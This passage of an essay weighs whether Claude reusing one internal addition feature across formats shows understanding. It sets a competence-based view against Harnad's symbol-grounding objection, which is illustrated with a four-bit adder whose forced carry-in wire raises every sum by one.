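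Someone who defines understanding as a competence can draw a stronger conclusion. A person who understands addition should recognise when a problem calls for it, even without a plus sign. Claude used the same feature for a bare sum, a journal's date and a table of observations. This is better evidence of a general ability than 10,000 correct answers to sums in one format.

Harnad holds that understanding requires symbols to mean something to the system itself, and none of these tests measures that. The four-bit adder would pass them. If an engineer forces its carry-in wire high and predicts that every total will rise by one, the prediction will be correct for all 256 pairs of inputs. The wire carries information and the circuit uses it, but few people would conclude that the adder understands what a number is.
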